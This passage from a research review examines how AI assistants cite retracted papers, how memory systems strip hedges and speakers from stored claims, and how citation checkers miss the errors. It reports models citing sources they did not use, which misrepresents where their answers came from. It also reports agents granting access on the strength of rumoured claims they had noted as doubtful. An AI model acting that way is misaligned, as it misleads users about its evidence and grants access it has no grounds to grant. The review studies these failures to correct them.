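Later papers can also keep a retracted finding in circulation, as the *Cureus* study did for bixonimania. Gracia looked up 397 retracted papers and found that 212 (53 percent) were cited a year or more after retraction. He could confirm how the later paper used the retracted one in only 24 cases. None of those later papers mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results.

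### What happens when assistants can search?

An assistant with web search may find a retraction notice, but only if it searches for one. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) tested nine free assistants on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Three of the assistants (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) were designed for academic research. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why.

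| Assistant | All five answers correct | Retracted paper in overview or list without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

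The researchers suggest that the academic tools did badly because they rely on fixed databases that miss recent retractions. The scoring was strict, since describing a retracted paper as "controversial" counted as wrong, and one wrong answer out of five failed the whole set. The scoring in the right-hand column is more lenient, because an assistant that never found the paper could not be penalised for omitting a warning. Copilot's low figure may therefore reflect what it retrieved more than how well it recognised retractions. All these products have changed since 2025.

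Assistants may also be more likely to notice a retraction when more has been written about it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested assistants on a famous retracted paper and an obscure one. Ai2 Scholar QA, a research assistant, mentioned the retraction of the famous paper but summarised the obscure one without a warning. Tay suspects it relied on criticism in other articles, which the obscure paper lacked. The "deep research" tools from OpenAI and Google, which search the general web, found a Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper. Undermind, another research assistant, missed the famous paper's retraction but caught the obscure one's, apparently because its record for that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

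Tay also uploaded PDFs of a retracted paper and asked for summaries. NotebookLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, a ChatGPT model with web search, summarised it without a warning even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped in large letters across its pages. They tended to notice the stamp only if Tay asked whether the journal had retracted the paper, just as the models in the training experiment could recognise disclaimers when a question directed them there. Tay tried only a few papers, so these tests show that such failures can happen but not how often.

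Larger tests had similar results. Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess the quality of 217 papers 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or were the subject of serious concerns, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on publication bias and AI research tools, cites another study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell papers in their answers.

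### Attaching the retraction to the paper

Developers can check each paper against a list of retractions instead of relying on the model's memory. Consensus began doing this after MIT Technology Review tested four research tools in 2025. According to the AI Incident Database, Consensus had cited 18 retracted papers without noting the retractions. It cited five of the same papers after the company added retraction data from publishers, web crawling and Retraction Watch, so the improvement came from better records rather than from a model that was better at judging research.

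Elicit, another of the tools, removes papers marked as retracted in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. OpenAlex seems to be a good source for this, since it flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample. A tool still has to match its copy of a paper to the right record. For uploaded PDFs, Tay proposes that the software extract the paper's DOI (a permanent identifier), look up its status and warn the user even if the PDF shows no sign of a retraction.

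The status must then reach the model that writes the answer. A badge in the search results doesn't help if the model receives only the abstract. Tay found that Scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant could summarise a paper without mentioning its label, even when the record was labelled correctly.

Another of Gracia's experiments shows how much the label can help when the model does receive it. He showed five models 59 pairs of passages from EU laws, one as first published and the other as officially corrected, and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly in 99 to 100 percent of cases, and Mistral 7B, the smallest,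 in 65 percent. The labels made the answer nearly explicit, and Gracia asked directly about status, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would mention a correction in an ordinary summary.

Some tools, including Scopus AI, leave out retracted papers. This is the safest choice for someone who wants to know whether a treatment works, because the assistant can't retrieve a retracted paper and then omit the warning. But it would also stop an assistant from explaining why a journal retracted a famous study. Tay therefore recommends leaving retracted papers out by default, with an option to include them if they are clearly marked. He suggests adding the mark with ordinary software, so that it doesn't depend on the language model, and also giving the model the retraction notice.

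*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that allows for legitimate citations of this kind:

> score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

The score is 1 minus the fraction of supporting citations that are to retracted papers and carry no warning. An answer that cites ten papers as support, including two retracted ones without a warning, therefore scores 0.8. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction doesn't lower the score. If an answer has no supporting citations, the denominator is set to 1, so an answer that repeats a retracted finding without citing anything gets a perfect score.

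These repairs work for retracted papers because organisations such as Retraction Watch keep lists of them. A developer could label everything from *The Onion* as satire, but would also have to label the copy of the article on the geological software company's website. Satirical columns in otherwise serious newspapers and jokes on forums carry no official notice.

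## What happens to a claim's standing when an assistant stores it in memory?

An assistant with long-term memory writes many of the texts that it later retrieves, so it has more control over how they label claims than it has over websites. Its notes could include each claim's *standing*, meaning who made the claim, how sure they were and when it was true. In tests from 2026, memory software often dropped this information and stored rumours as facts.

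Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote three of the main studies, which mostly use small sets of invented claims. They show that the error happens and identify some of the factors that affect it, but they don't show how common it is in everyday use.

### From conversation to note

After a conversation, a language model records what seems worth keeping as short statements. The system stores these notes, searches them when the user returns, and pastes the closest matches into the prompt. The model that reads a note usually doesn't see the original conversation, so it can't recover anything the note left out.

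Developers want notes that are short, quick to process and easy to find. Words such as "reportedly" and "she said" take up space but rarely change the answer to a question like "What is Alice's job?" Kwon (2026) points out in *FACTWASH* that a compression method can therefore drop them and still score well on length, speed and accuracy.

In Kwon's example, a user reports that "someone said" Alice had been promoted that morning. The resulting note reads "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026". Another part of the system later reads the note and gives Alice access she should not have. Kwon presents this as a claim stored without its standing, but the note also changed the promotion into administrator status, which nobody had mentioned.

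Kwon reproduced this kind of error with mem0, a software package that gives assistants long-term memory. An access-control agent using ordinary mem0 granted the request. When Kwon added a check that kept the words "someone said", the agent referred the request to someone else.

A claim's standing can also depend on its grammar. "I am working at Corvida" suggests a job that may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" suggests a settled one. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave three models 381 pairs of statements that differed only in this way. In 210 pairs, the model rewrote "is working" as "works" and kept the other statement's tense, and the reverse never happened. The new note is true when the model writes it, but a later reader has less reason to check whether the user still has the job.

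Some systems also rewrite their notes repeatedly. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) describe a user who hoped to set up a sports academy but was recorded in a note as "actively building" it. They tracked how often notes changed the recorded status of an event as planned, uncertain or real. The rate rose from 15.8 percent at first writing to 78.1 percent by the fourth round of rewriting for a Gemma model, and from 12.0 to 92.6 percent for a Qwen model. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

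### How many bad notes have lost their standing?

Notes can go wrong in many other ways. In an automated audit reported in *Ground Truth First* (2026), the better of two note-writing methods recorded only 84.5 percent of facts correctly. Kwon sorted the bad notes from two collections by type of error to find out how many of the errors involved standing.

| Source of the notes | Bad notes | Lost a hedge, speaker, denial or limit | Share |
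|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations containing hearsay | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Business emails | 29 | 2 | 7% |

The percentages are shares of the bad notes, not of all notes. The emails came from Enron, the energy company, and Kwon chose threads with quoted or forwarded messages. A model wrote 1,415 notes from them, and Kwon labelled 101 of them without knowing which the checking software had flagged. Most of the bad notes contained invented or wrongly inferred claims. For example, the sender of one email asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics team could build a report, and the model's note recorded Lynn as working with Steve in logistics.

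Kwon wrote the conversations to contain hearsay, so 55 percent is probably higher than the share in ordinary conversation. The labels are also uncertain. When Kwon labelled 40 of the email notes a second time, only 28 labels stayed the same. The gap between the two collections is large enough to suggest a real difference, but the precise size of that difference is uncertain.

### Finding lost hedges with a word list

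Kwon's free checking program, also called FACTWASH, compares each note with the conversation before the system stores it. It matches each sentence in the note to the sentence in the conversation that shares the most content words with it. Five checks then look for a denial, condition, hedge, speaker or date that the note left out. Two more look for totals that no longer add up or whose inputs are missing. If nothing in the conversation matches, the program reports that it couldn't check the note.

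The program needs no language model because it relies on lists of words, such as "reportedly" for hedges and "said" for speakers. Kwon tested the lists on sentences that other researchers had labelled in biomedical texts, encyclopaedias and news articles. Kwon used half the documents to find words missing from the lists and the other half to measure the results.

| What the list detects | Recall before adding words | Recall after | Precision after |
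|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Hedges | 47% | 66% | 89% |
| Speakers | 42% | 49% | 91% |

English has fairly few common words for "not", so Kwon could list nearly all of them. People have many more ways to signal doubt or hearsay, and the program missed "overheard", "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is". In another test, Kwon added 40 expressions to catch a set of unusual phrasings. Recall on that set rose from 25 to 92 percent, but it was 14 percent on a new set written afterwards. Three more rounds of additions raised it to 29 percent.

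A language model can find some of the hedges and attributions that a word list misses. Kwon asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether single sentences contained a hedge or named a source, using 200 sentences for each task. The model found 79 percent of the hedges and 60 percent of the attributions, while the word list found 62 percent and 45 percent. Precision was about the same for both.

Asking a model whether a whole note would mislead someone worked less well. Of the 20 misleading notes in a set of 44 real ones, Haiku caught 30 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 caught half, and the word-list program caught 95 percent. The models often approved a note because it preserved the "core fact", even though it had lost the hedge. The 95 percent figure is probably too high, because the notes came from a collection that Kwon had also used to tune the program.

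Kwon also ran the program on notes that mem0 wrote about ten rumours. Mem0 stored nothing for two of them, and the program flagged five of the eight notes it did store. In one, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" had become "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The program also wrongly flagged one of five notes from well-sourced statements.

### Labelled fields and bracketed asides

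A memory system could avoid much of this detection work by always recording standing in the same place. *Explicit, Not Longer* tests whether this also helps it survive compression. Applied to the garlic drops, the two main formats would look like this:

> Garlic drops cure ear infections.
> SOURCE: the author's neighbour
> CERTAINTY: unconfirmed

> Garlic drops cure ear infections (per the author's neighbour; unconfirmed).

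Kwon wrote 60 claims in both formats, on subjects such as medicine, news and scheduling. Each went into a batch of eight notes, which a model had to compress into 25 words or, in a harder version, 12. The same model then read only the compressed text and judged whether the claim appeared as a fact, appeared with its standing, or was missing. The table shows how often the claim kept its standing.

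| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku, 60 new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled field | 30.3% | 56.1% | 28.6% |
| Bracketed aside | 14.4% | 40.8% | 13.1% |
| Claims that did better as a field | 37 | 30 | 38 |
| Claims that did better as an aside | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Labelled fields reduced the loss of standing by about 15 percentage points on both models, although Haiku still lost it more than two-thirds of the time. With the 25-word limit, Haiku turned 28 percent of the claims with asides into bare facts, compared with 11 percent of those with labelled fields. The rest either kept their standing or disappeared.

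The last column shows a replication. An earlier test with ten claims had found no clear effect, and Kwon had written the other 50 after seeing that result, so the new claims may have happened to favour fields. Kwon therefore wrote 60 more, published a prediction and a rule for judging it, and then ran the test. The result matched the prediction.

Kwon tried other formats to find out why fields work. Adding labels to otherwise similar notes raised retention by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Writing the standing as full sentences ("This came from the neighbour. It is unconfirmed.") instead of fragments added 12.5 points on Haiku but almost nothing on Sonnet. Lengthening the aside with an irrelevant sentence didn't help either model.

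Overall, full sentences did about as well as labelled fields, though the test was too small to show that they are equally good. One advantage of fields is that simple software can check whether they are filled in. But it can't reliably check whether the contents are right, and a rumour marked "asserted" could be worse than one with no label.

Fields worked least well when sources disagreed. Three of the six claims they handled worst involved a conflict, such as the earlier Helsinki and Berlin example, in which two sources share one field. Kwon suggests allowing several sources but did not test this.

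Existing memory systems also lose disagreements. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on conflicts between sources, between contexts and between a user's habits at different times. Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7 percent of cases and mem0 in 69.1 percent, while A-mem and MemOS did so in fewer than half.

The evidence for fields is still narrow. One person wrote all the claims, in English, and was the only human to check the results. Both models came from Anthropic and are now several releases old. Fields helped only a little when the models had more room, so they matter mainly for systems that compress heavily.

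### A label can survive and still be ignored

Keeping a claim's standing in a note helps only if the model that reads the note takes that standing into account. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with an agent that could grant a request, deny it or refer it to someone else. Alice was only allowed to view files, but the agent's memory contained the claim, worded in various ways, that she was an administrator. The table shows how often the agent wrongly granted access.

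| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| "System of record" (false) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
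| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81 percent depends on the mix of requests, so only the differences between rows matter. Naming a user as the source changed little except on Haiku. Adding "probably" made most models much more careful, but "reportedly" had almost no effect. When GPT-4o mini and Llama granted access based on a claim marked "reportedly", they never discussed the word in their explanations. Sonnet acknowledged the doubt in 18 of 19 cases and granted access anyway.

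Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted access only 5 percent of the time on average across three kinds of hearsay wording, including "reportedly".

Kwon also tried tagging a confident statement as unverified. In one test, this lowered the rate of wrong grants from 77 to 18 percent on Sonnet but made no difference on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Telling the agent not to trust the memory stopped all wrong grants, but the agent also referred every request when the memory was correct. When three of the models were given a reliable staff directory to check, they made no wrong grants and still approved legitimate requests.

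The paper's title refers to its claim that memory software turns hedged remarks into confident facts. In the main test, Mem0 and LangMem, another memory package, stored all five versions of a planted remark as confident facts. This is weak evidence for the claim because versions such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" contained no hedge. Storing these versions removed only the fact that a user had said them. A smaller test of a third system, Zep, is more convincing. Zep stored 11 of 12 remarks beginning "rumor has it" as plain facts, but none of the 12 that used "probably".

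These results are compatible with the benefit of labelled fields because the two studies measured different steps. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, the reader had to say how the note presented the claim, so it had reason to check the certainty label. Kwon's access agent had to decide whether to grant a request, and it could see a warning without acting on it. Kwon did not test notes with labelled fields, so the agent might ignore "CERTAINTY: rumor" just as some models ignored the "unverified" tag.

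Writing the doubt into the claim itself may be safer. When Kwon told the note-writing model to preserve hedges, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 percent. The agent still acted on claims that users had stated firmly.

Panthi and colleagues came closer to testing storage and use together. They had a model write notes about 120 facts, both as ordinary text and as records that included the user's exact words. A second model, GLM-5.2, could then act on a note or first ask the user to confirm it. With ordinary notes, it treated "works" and "is working" almost alike, acting only on the "works" version in 23 pairs and only on the "is working" version in 19. With the records, those counts were 113 and 18, so GLM-5.2 was much more likely to check facts that sounded temporary.

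Other models used the same evidence differently in a related test. Kimi K2.6 acted more often on the temporary-sounding notes, Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note at least a month old, and Gemma 4 31B never asked. Preserving the user's words therefore allows a model to be careful but doesn't ensure it.

### How far this applies to web pages

Web page authors decide how to express doubt, and few add a field recording how certain a claim is. A RAG system could add one while preparing the page for search, but it would first have to recognise that "My neighbour says garlic drops cure ear infections" reports the neighbour's view. Word lists solve only part of this recognition problem, which was described earlier. If the system mislabelled the claim, every later answer that used it would start from the wrong label.

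Many RAG systems copy passages unchanged instead of rewriting them as notes. Kwon included a similar system as a comparison, which stored each message word for word with its speaker. With this system, Sonnet 4.6 never wrongly granted access, but the other four models granted access as often as they had with rewritten notes. Copying a passage therefore preserves its standing but doesn't ensure that the model takes that standing into account.

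Search is unlikely to separate firm claims from doubtful ones either. In the embedding model Kwon tested, adding "probably" or "reportedly" to the claim about Alice changed its embedding no more than rewording the claim without changing its level of confidence did. A page that hedges a claim could therefore rank about as high as one that asserts it.

The memory studies apply more directly when an assistant summarises pages before answering, or takes notes during a long search. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to lose conversational hedges, while formal hedges became relatively more prominent. A summary may therefore be more likely to omit a casual "I think" about garlic drops than a doctor's "evidence is limited".

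Checking a second source is also harder on the web than with Kwon's staff directory, which was always right, because a second page about garlic drops may have copied the first. It is easier for an assistant to keep the original sentence and its link next to each summary, as Panthi and colleagues did with the user's words. The assistant can then check who recommended the drops in the original sentence rather than in its own paraphrase.

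## Do citations and support checks catch the error?

A strict support check would catch most cases where an answer treats a claim the source only reports as one it endorses. Automatic checks are often more lenient, and they can remove the attribution to a speaker from an answer before testing it. An unchecked citation doesn't prevent the error, but a reader who follows the link may discover it.

### The "according to" test

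Much of the research on citations relies on a definition called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). In simplified form:

> A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a typical listener would agree that "according to *P*, *s*".

*P* can be a whole document or a single sentence from one. The sentence being tested must make sense by itself, so a short answer has to be expanded into a full sentence first. If a user asks whether garlic drops cure ear infections and the assistant answers "Yes", the sentence to test is "Garlic drops cure ear infections."

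Suppose a news article says "The senator said the app is dangerous", reports the company's denial and takes no side. "According to the article, the senator said the app is dangerous" is true, but "According to the article, the app is dangerous" is false, because only the senator makes that claim. An answer therefore fails the test if it presents a quotation as the source's own claim. It also fails if it states flatly that garlic drops work when the page calls the cure a myth or says only that it "may" work.

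People are sometimes less strict in conversation, and might say "according to the *New York Times*, the chairman resigned" when the newspaper had only quoted the company. The definition leaves some room for this, since whoever runs the test chooses how confident the listener must be. But Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to be strict and to fail an answer if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail. In one of their examples, "late 1904" fails because the source has only "1904". Annotators also had to imagine that they had written the source and ask whether they would call the answer accurate. A reporter who had quoted the senator without taking a side would presumably object to "The app is dangerous."

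The result depends on how much of the page counts as *P*. If *P* is the clinic's whole page on ear care, the garlic drops fail the test because of the heading "Do not do any of these at home". If *P* is only the chunk containing the last two items, nothing in it contradicts the advice. A check that uses the same chunk as the answer can make the same mistake.

AIS doesn't cover commands, since "according to the hospital, hold the person down" isn't a statement that can be true or false. An evaluator would first have to turn the seizure snippet into a statement like "The hospital recommends holding the person down", which clearly fails.

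Even trained people miss some errors. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators, five of whom judged each answer. Two of the researchers also rated 50 news summaries and 50 answers to questions. Individual annotators agreed with them about whether the source supported the text for 86 percent of the summaries and 78 percent of the answers. When they disagreed, the annotators tended to be more lenient. Most disagreements about answers concerned names, such as whether a page that mentions only "Mayer" is about John Mayer, so these figures are weak evidence about quotations.

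One of the published examples does involve a change of speaker. In a summary that the annotators approved, a football manager asks his players to write a promise on a sheet of paper, but in the article, the manager wrote the promise and asked the players to sign it.

### How software applies the test

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers often use software instead. A typical check has three steps:

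1. **Split the answer.** A language model breaks it into small claims, because one sentence may contain both supported and unsupported statements.
2. **Find the evidence.** The software collects the cited passages or searches the sources for text close to each claim.
3. **Test for entailment.** Another model estimates whether the evidence entails the claim (if the evidence is true, the claim must be too), contradicts it or does neither.

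An assistant might answer "The app is dangerous" and link to the article about the senator. The answer contains only one claim, and the software finds the sentence "The senator said the app is dangerous." In this invented example, the entailment model gives a 65 percent probability that the sentence entails the claim, 2 percent that it contradicts the claim, and 33 percent that it does neither.

A checker that requires an entailment score of 90 percent rejects the answer, but one that requires only 50 percent accepts it. A checker that looks only for contradictions also accepts it, because the senator's remark doesn't contradict the claim. The same model can therefore catch or miss the error, depending on a setting the developer chooses.

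Using several passages can make a checker even more lenient. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested a common kind of entailment checker by giving each claim its highest score from any retrieved passage:

> support(claim) = the highest probability, across all passages, that a passage entails the claim

The checker uses a claim's highest score across all the retrieved pages so that it doesn't lose marks when an answer cites the wrong passage. Suppose an assistant retrieves a herbalist's page that recommends garlic drops and a clinic's page that calls them a myth. The claim that garlic drops work might score 0.95 against the herbalist's page and 0.01 against the clinic's. It gets 0.95 even if the assistant cited the clinic. This rule can show that some page supports a claim, but the checker must test the cited page separately to catch a citation to a page that rejects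 it.

### How splitting can delete the speaker

The splitting step can introduce attitude loss into the check. The table shows what happens with the article about the senator as the source.

| Answer | Claim after splitting | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The app is dangerous." | "The app is dangerous." | Rejects a bad answer | Accepts a bad answer |
| "The senator said the app is dangerous." | "The senator said the app is dangerous." | Accepts a good answer | Accepts a good answer |
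| "The senator said the app is dangerous." | "The app is dangerous." | Rejects a good answer | Accepts a good answer |
| "The police said the app is dangerous." | "The app is dangerous." | Rejects a bad answer | Accepts a bad answer |

In the last row, the lenient checker cannot detect that the answer names the wrong speaker, because the claim it checks no longer includes a speaker. The third row shows a more practical problem. A developer who sees a strict checker reject accurate answers may relax it, and it will then accept "The app is dangerous."

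*Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) describes how its software splits a sentence from an interview into a core sentence, "Witness memories don't get better with time", and a second sentence that begins "This is what she said". The software links the two with the label "Attribution", which preserves the connection between the claim and its speaker. But a checker that tested each sentence separately would treat the interviewee's opinion about memory as a plain fact.

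Language models need instructions for splitting a text into claims, and those instructions vary in how they treat speakers. The prompt in *DecMetrics* (2025) has rules for preserving names and replacing pronouns, but none for words such as "said". It does require the claims to cover the full meaning, so a model that follows this rule closely might keep the speaker. However, even the prompt's own example loses some context. It splits a sentence about a performer called Ash into four claims, one of which, "The range includes quirky and offbeat roles", doesn't identify whose range it is.

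The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) explicitly treats "X says Y" as a checkable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculation.

A rule like this is useful because general measures of splitting can miss a lost speaker. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, measure how many names, dates, numbers and similar details survive:

> preservation rate = details that appear in at least one of the claims / details in the original sentence

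If "Senator Ortiz said the app is dangerous" is split into the claims "Senator Ortiz made a statement" and "The app is dangerous," the preservation rate is a perfect 1 because the senator's name appears in one of them. But the second claim is no longer attributed to the senator.

Claimify, the system in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), puts the context it infers in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." Developers could use brackets to name speakers too, for example "The app is dangerous [according to the senator]." But the entailment model would have to treat the bracketed text as part of the claim, and Kwon's memory experiments suggest that a later rewriting step could easily drop it.

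Splitting an answer into claims can also remove advice before anyone checks it. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* excludes instructions and suggestions, as the audit of Google's AI Overviews did.

### How accurate are the checkers?

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) used two checkers in their audit of Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit users' posts and comments. They asked it each of 10,000 questions three times and tested 2,000 claims from the answers. Unlike some other researchers, they counted recommendations as claims.

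The two checkers were MiniCheck, a model designed for this task, and GPT-4o mini. Each compared a claim with the comments quoted in the answer, the other comments listed as sources, and the eight most similar unused comments from the retrieved discussions. The table shows how many claims had no support in any of these comments.

| Checker's verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Unsupported according to MiniCheck | 28.8% |
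| Unsupported according to GPT-4o mini | 11.0% |
| Unsupported according to both | 8.7% |
| Unsupported according to at least one | 31.1% |

The two checkers agreed only moderately on the quoted comments (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and barely more than chance on the unused ones (0.09), so Goyal and colleagues don't treat either rate as the true one. The 8.7 percent figure is the more cautious one, but both checkers could still be wrong about the same claim.

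MiniCheck's record on a standard benchmark helps to explain the gap. Goyal and colleagues cite its *balanced accuracy* as 77.4 percent, where 50 percent is what guessing would achieve:

> balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) / 2

Suppose a checker correctly classifies 77.4 percent of supported claims and 77.4 percent of unsupported ones, and 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. It will catch 77 of those 100 and wrongly flag 203 of the other 900, so it flags 28 percent of the claims when only 10 percent are unsupported. That is close to the 28.8 percent MiniCheck flagged for Reddit Answers, so many of those flags could be false alarms. The calculation is only a rough guide, because MiniCheck may be better at one kind of claim than the other, and the audit flagged a claim only if all three sets of comments failed to support it.

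A single accuracy score also doesn't show how well a checker handles quotations, refutations and hedges. If 5 percent of the unsupported claims in a benchmark left out the original speaker, a checker could miss every one of them and lose only 2.5 points of balanced accuracy. Goyal and colleagues don't break down their results this way either. A better test would pair each quoted, refuted or hedged passage with one claim that keeps the source's attitude and another that drops it, and report the errors for each type of passage separately.

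### From personal experience to general advice

The Reddit audit does include some evidence on whether answers leave out the speaker. For 1,000 of the questions, Goyal and colleagues compared the answers with the comments quoted in them. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 percent of the comments but only 0.06 percent of the answers. When GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 answered the same questions after a required web search, such words made up 0.3 and 0.9 percent of their answers, respectively.

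Goyal and colleagues argue that this turns personal testimony into general advice. For example, the comment "I used garlic drops and my earache went away" might become "Garlic drops can relieve earache." A reader could no longer tell whether the claim came from one person or many. A lenient checker would probably accept the new sentence, since the comment describes the drops as working.

However, counting pronouns can't show how often this happens, because an answer can drop the "I" and still preserve the speaker, as in "One user's earache went away after they used garlic drops". Researchers would have to check whether each answer attributes the experience to someone.

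### Citations that didn't produce the answer

An assistant can also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a page it didn't use. To measure this, Abbas and colleagues looked for answers containing a date that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that date with a false one in the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false date, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. They left out answers that contained both dates or neither.

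> memory rate = answers with the original value / (answers with the original value + answers with the false value)

The table gives the results on ASQA, a collection of factual questions, and how often the models cited a passage for each kind of answer.

| Model | Memory rate | Answers from memory with a citation | Answers from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
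| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

All but the two smallest models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. A citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model relied on the source.

The rates depended on how far the dates were moved. When Abbas and colleagues moved them by 2 to 5 years, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.2 to 4.6 percent. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3 percent, perhaps because the model was less likely to accept the passages as true. They tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current commercial assistants.

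Entailment checkers could not tell which answers the models had given from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 for all six models. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the answer passes the check.

That is plausible for everyday use but doesn't fully explain this experiment, in which the researchers removed the original date from every passage. In all 35 cases where Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory, the cited passage lacked the date in the answer. The checker should have rejected these answers, but it gave them higher support scores on average than the answers that came from the passages (0.33 compared with 0.21). Since it missed an explicit difference in a date, it may also miss the omission of an attribution such as "the senator said".

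An answer from memory can look exactly like attitude loss. Suppose a model picked up the false claim in training that garlic drops cure ear infections. It repeats the claim from memory and cites the clinic's page about myths because the page covers the same subject. The user sees a refutation cited as support, but the error didn't come from misreading the page. Adding the heading to each chunk therefore wouldn't fix it, but a strict check of the cited page would catch it.

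### Exact quotations can still mislead

Some systems show the words that are supposed to support an answer. DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), was an early example. It wrote an answer, then the title of a web page and a quotation from that page. The software allowed only exact quotations, so the model couldn't invent evidence.

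Human raters saw the answer, the title and the quotation. They judged the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of 115 short factual questions and 67 percent of 121 questions that needed an explanation. Answers and evidence selected by people were rated plausible and supported for 83.5 percent of the factual questions.

A quotation can match the page word for word and still reverse its meaning. GopherCite could have answered "Yes" to the question about garlic drops and quoted the clinic's page exactly: "Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection." A rater might have noticed the problem if the page were titled "Dangerous home remedies", but not if it were titled "Ear care at home".

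GopherCite's training did little to prevent this. The model that scored its answers also received only the selected quotation, not the full page, so it couldn't penalise GopherCite for leaving out a heading. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their models could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. They also note that "supported" doesn't distinguish a statement about a fictional world from a true one.

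GopherCite wrote its answer before choosing the quotation, so the quotation could be a justification added afterwards. Other systems choose the evidence first. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports work from 2023 in which software selected important sentences from a document and GPT-3.5 then rewrote them as a readable summary. The researchers compared these summaries with ones GPT-3.5 wrote from the full documents.

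Analysts found the summaries based on selected sentences easier to trace to their sources. In sets of news articles and cybersecurity reports, the sentences offered as evidence fully supported at least 74 percent of the summary sentences. For short texts about disasters, many from social media, they fully supported 58.9 percent. But the comparison favoured this method, because the software looked for evidence only among the selected sentences. With the short news summaries, the analysts saw a large part of that selection each time.

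Choosing evidence first makes it more likely that the answer comes from the cited text, but it doesn't ensure that the selected sentences include the author's attitude. If the selection left out "I heard this from my neighbour", GPT-3.5 couldn't have restored it, because it was told to rewrite the sentences without adding new information.

A safer system would select the claim together with its speaker, any heading that applies to it, and any sentence in which the author accepts or rejects it. It could then quote the clinic as saying, "Do not do any of these at home: […] Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection." This quotation is longer than the instruction alone, but readers can see that the clinic advises against the drops.

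### What a reader gains from a citation

A working link lets readers check an answer, but not every citation has one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) estimates that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents never existed. If the page does exist, the reader still has to find the relevant passage and read enough around it to learn whose claim it is and whether the author agrees.

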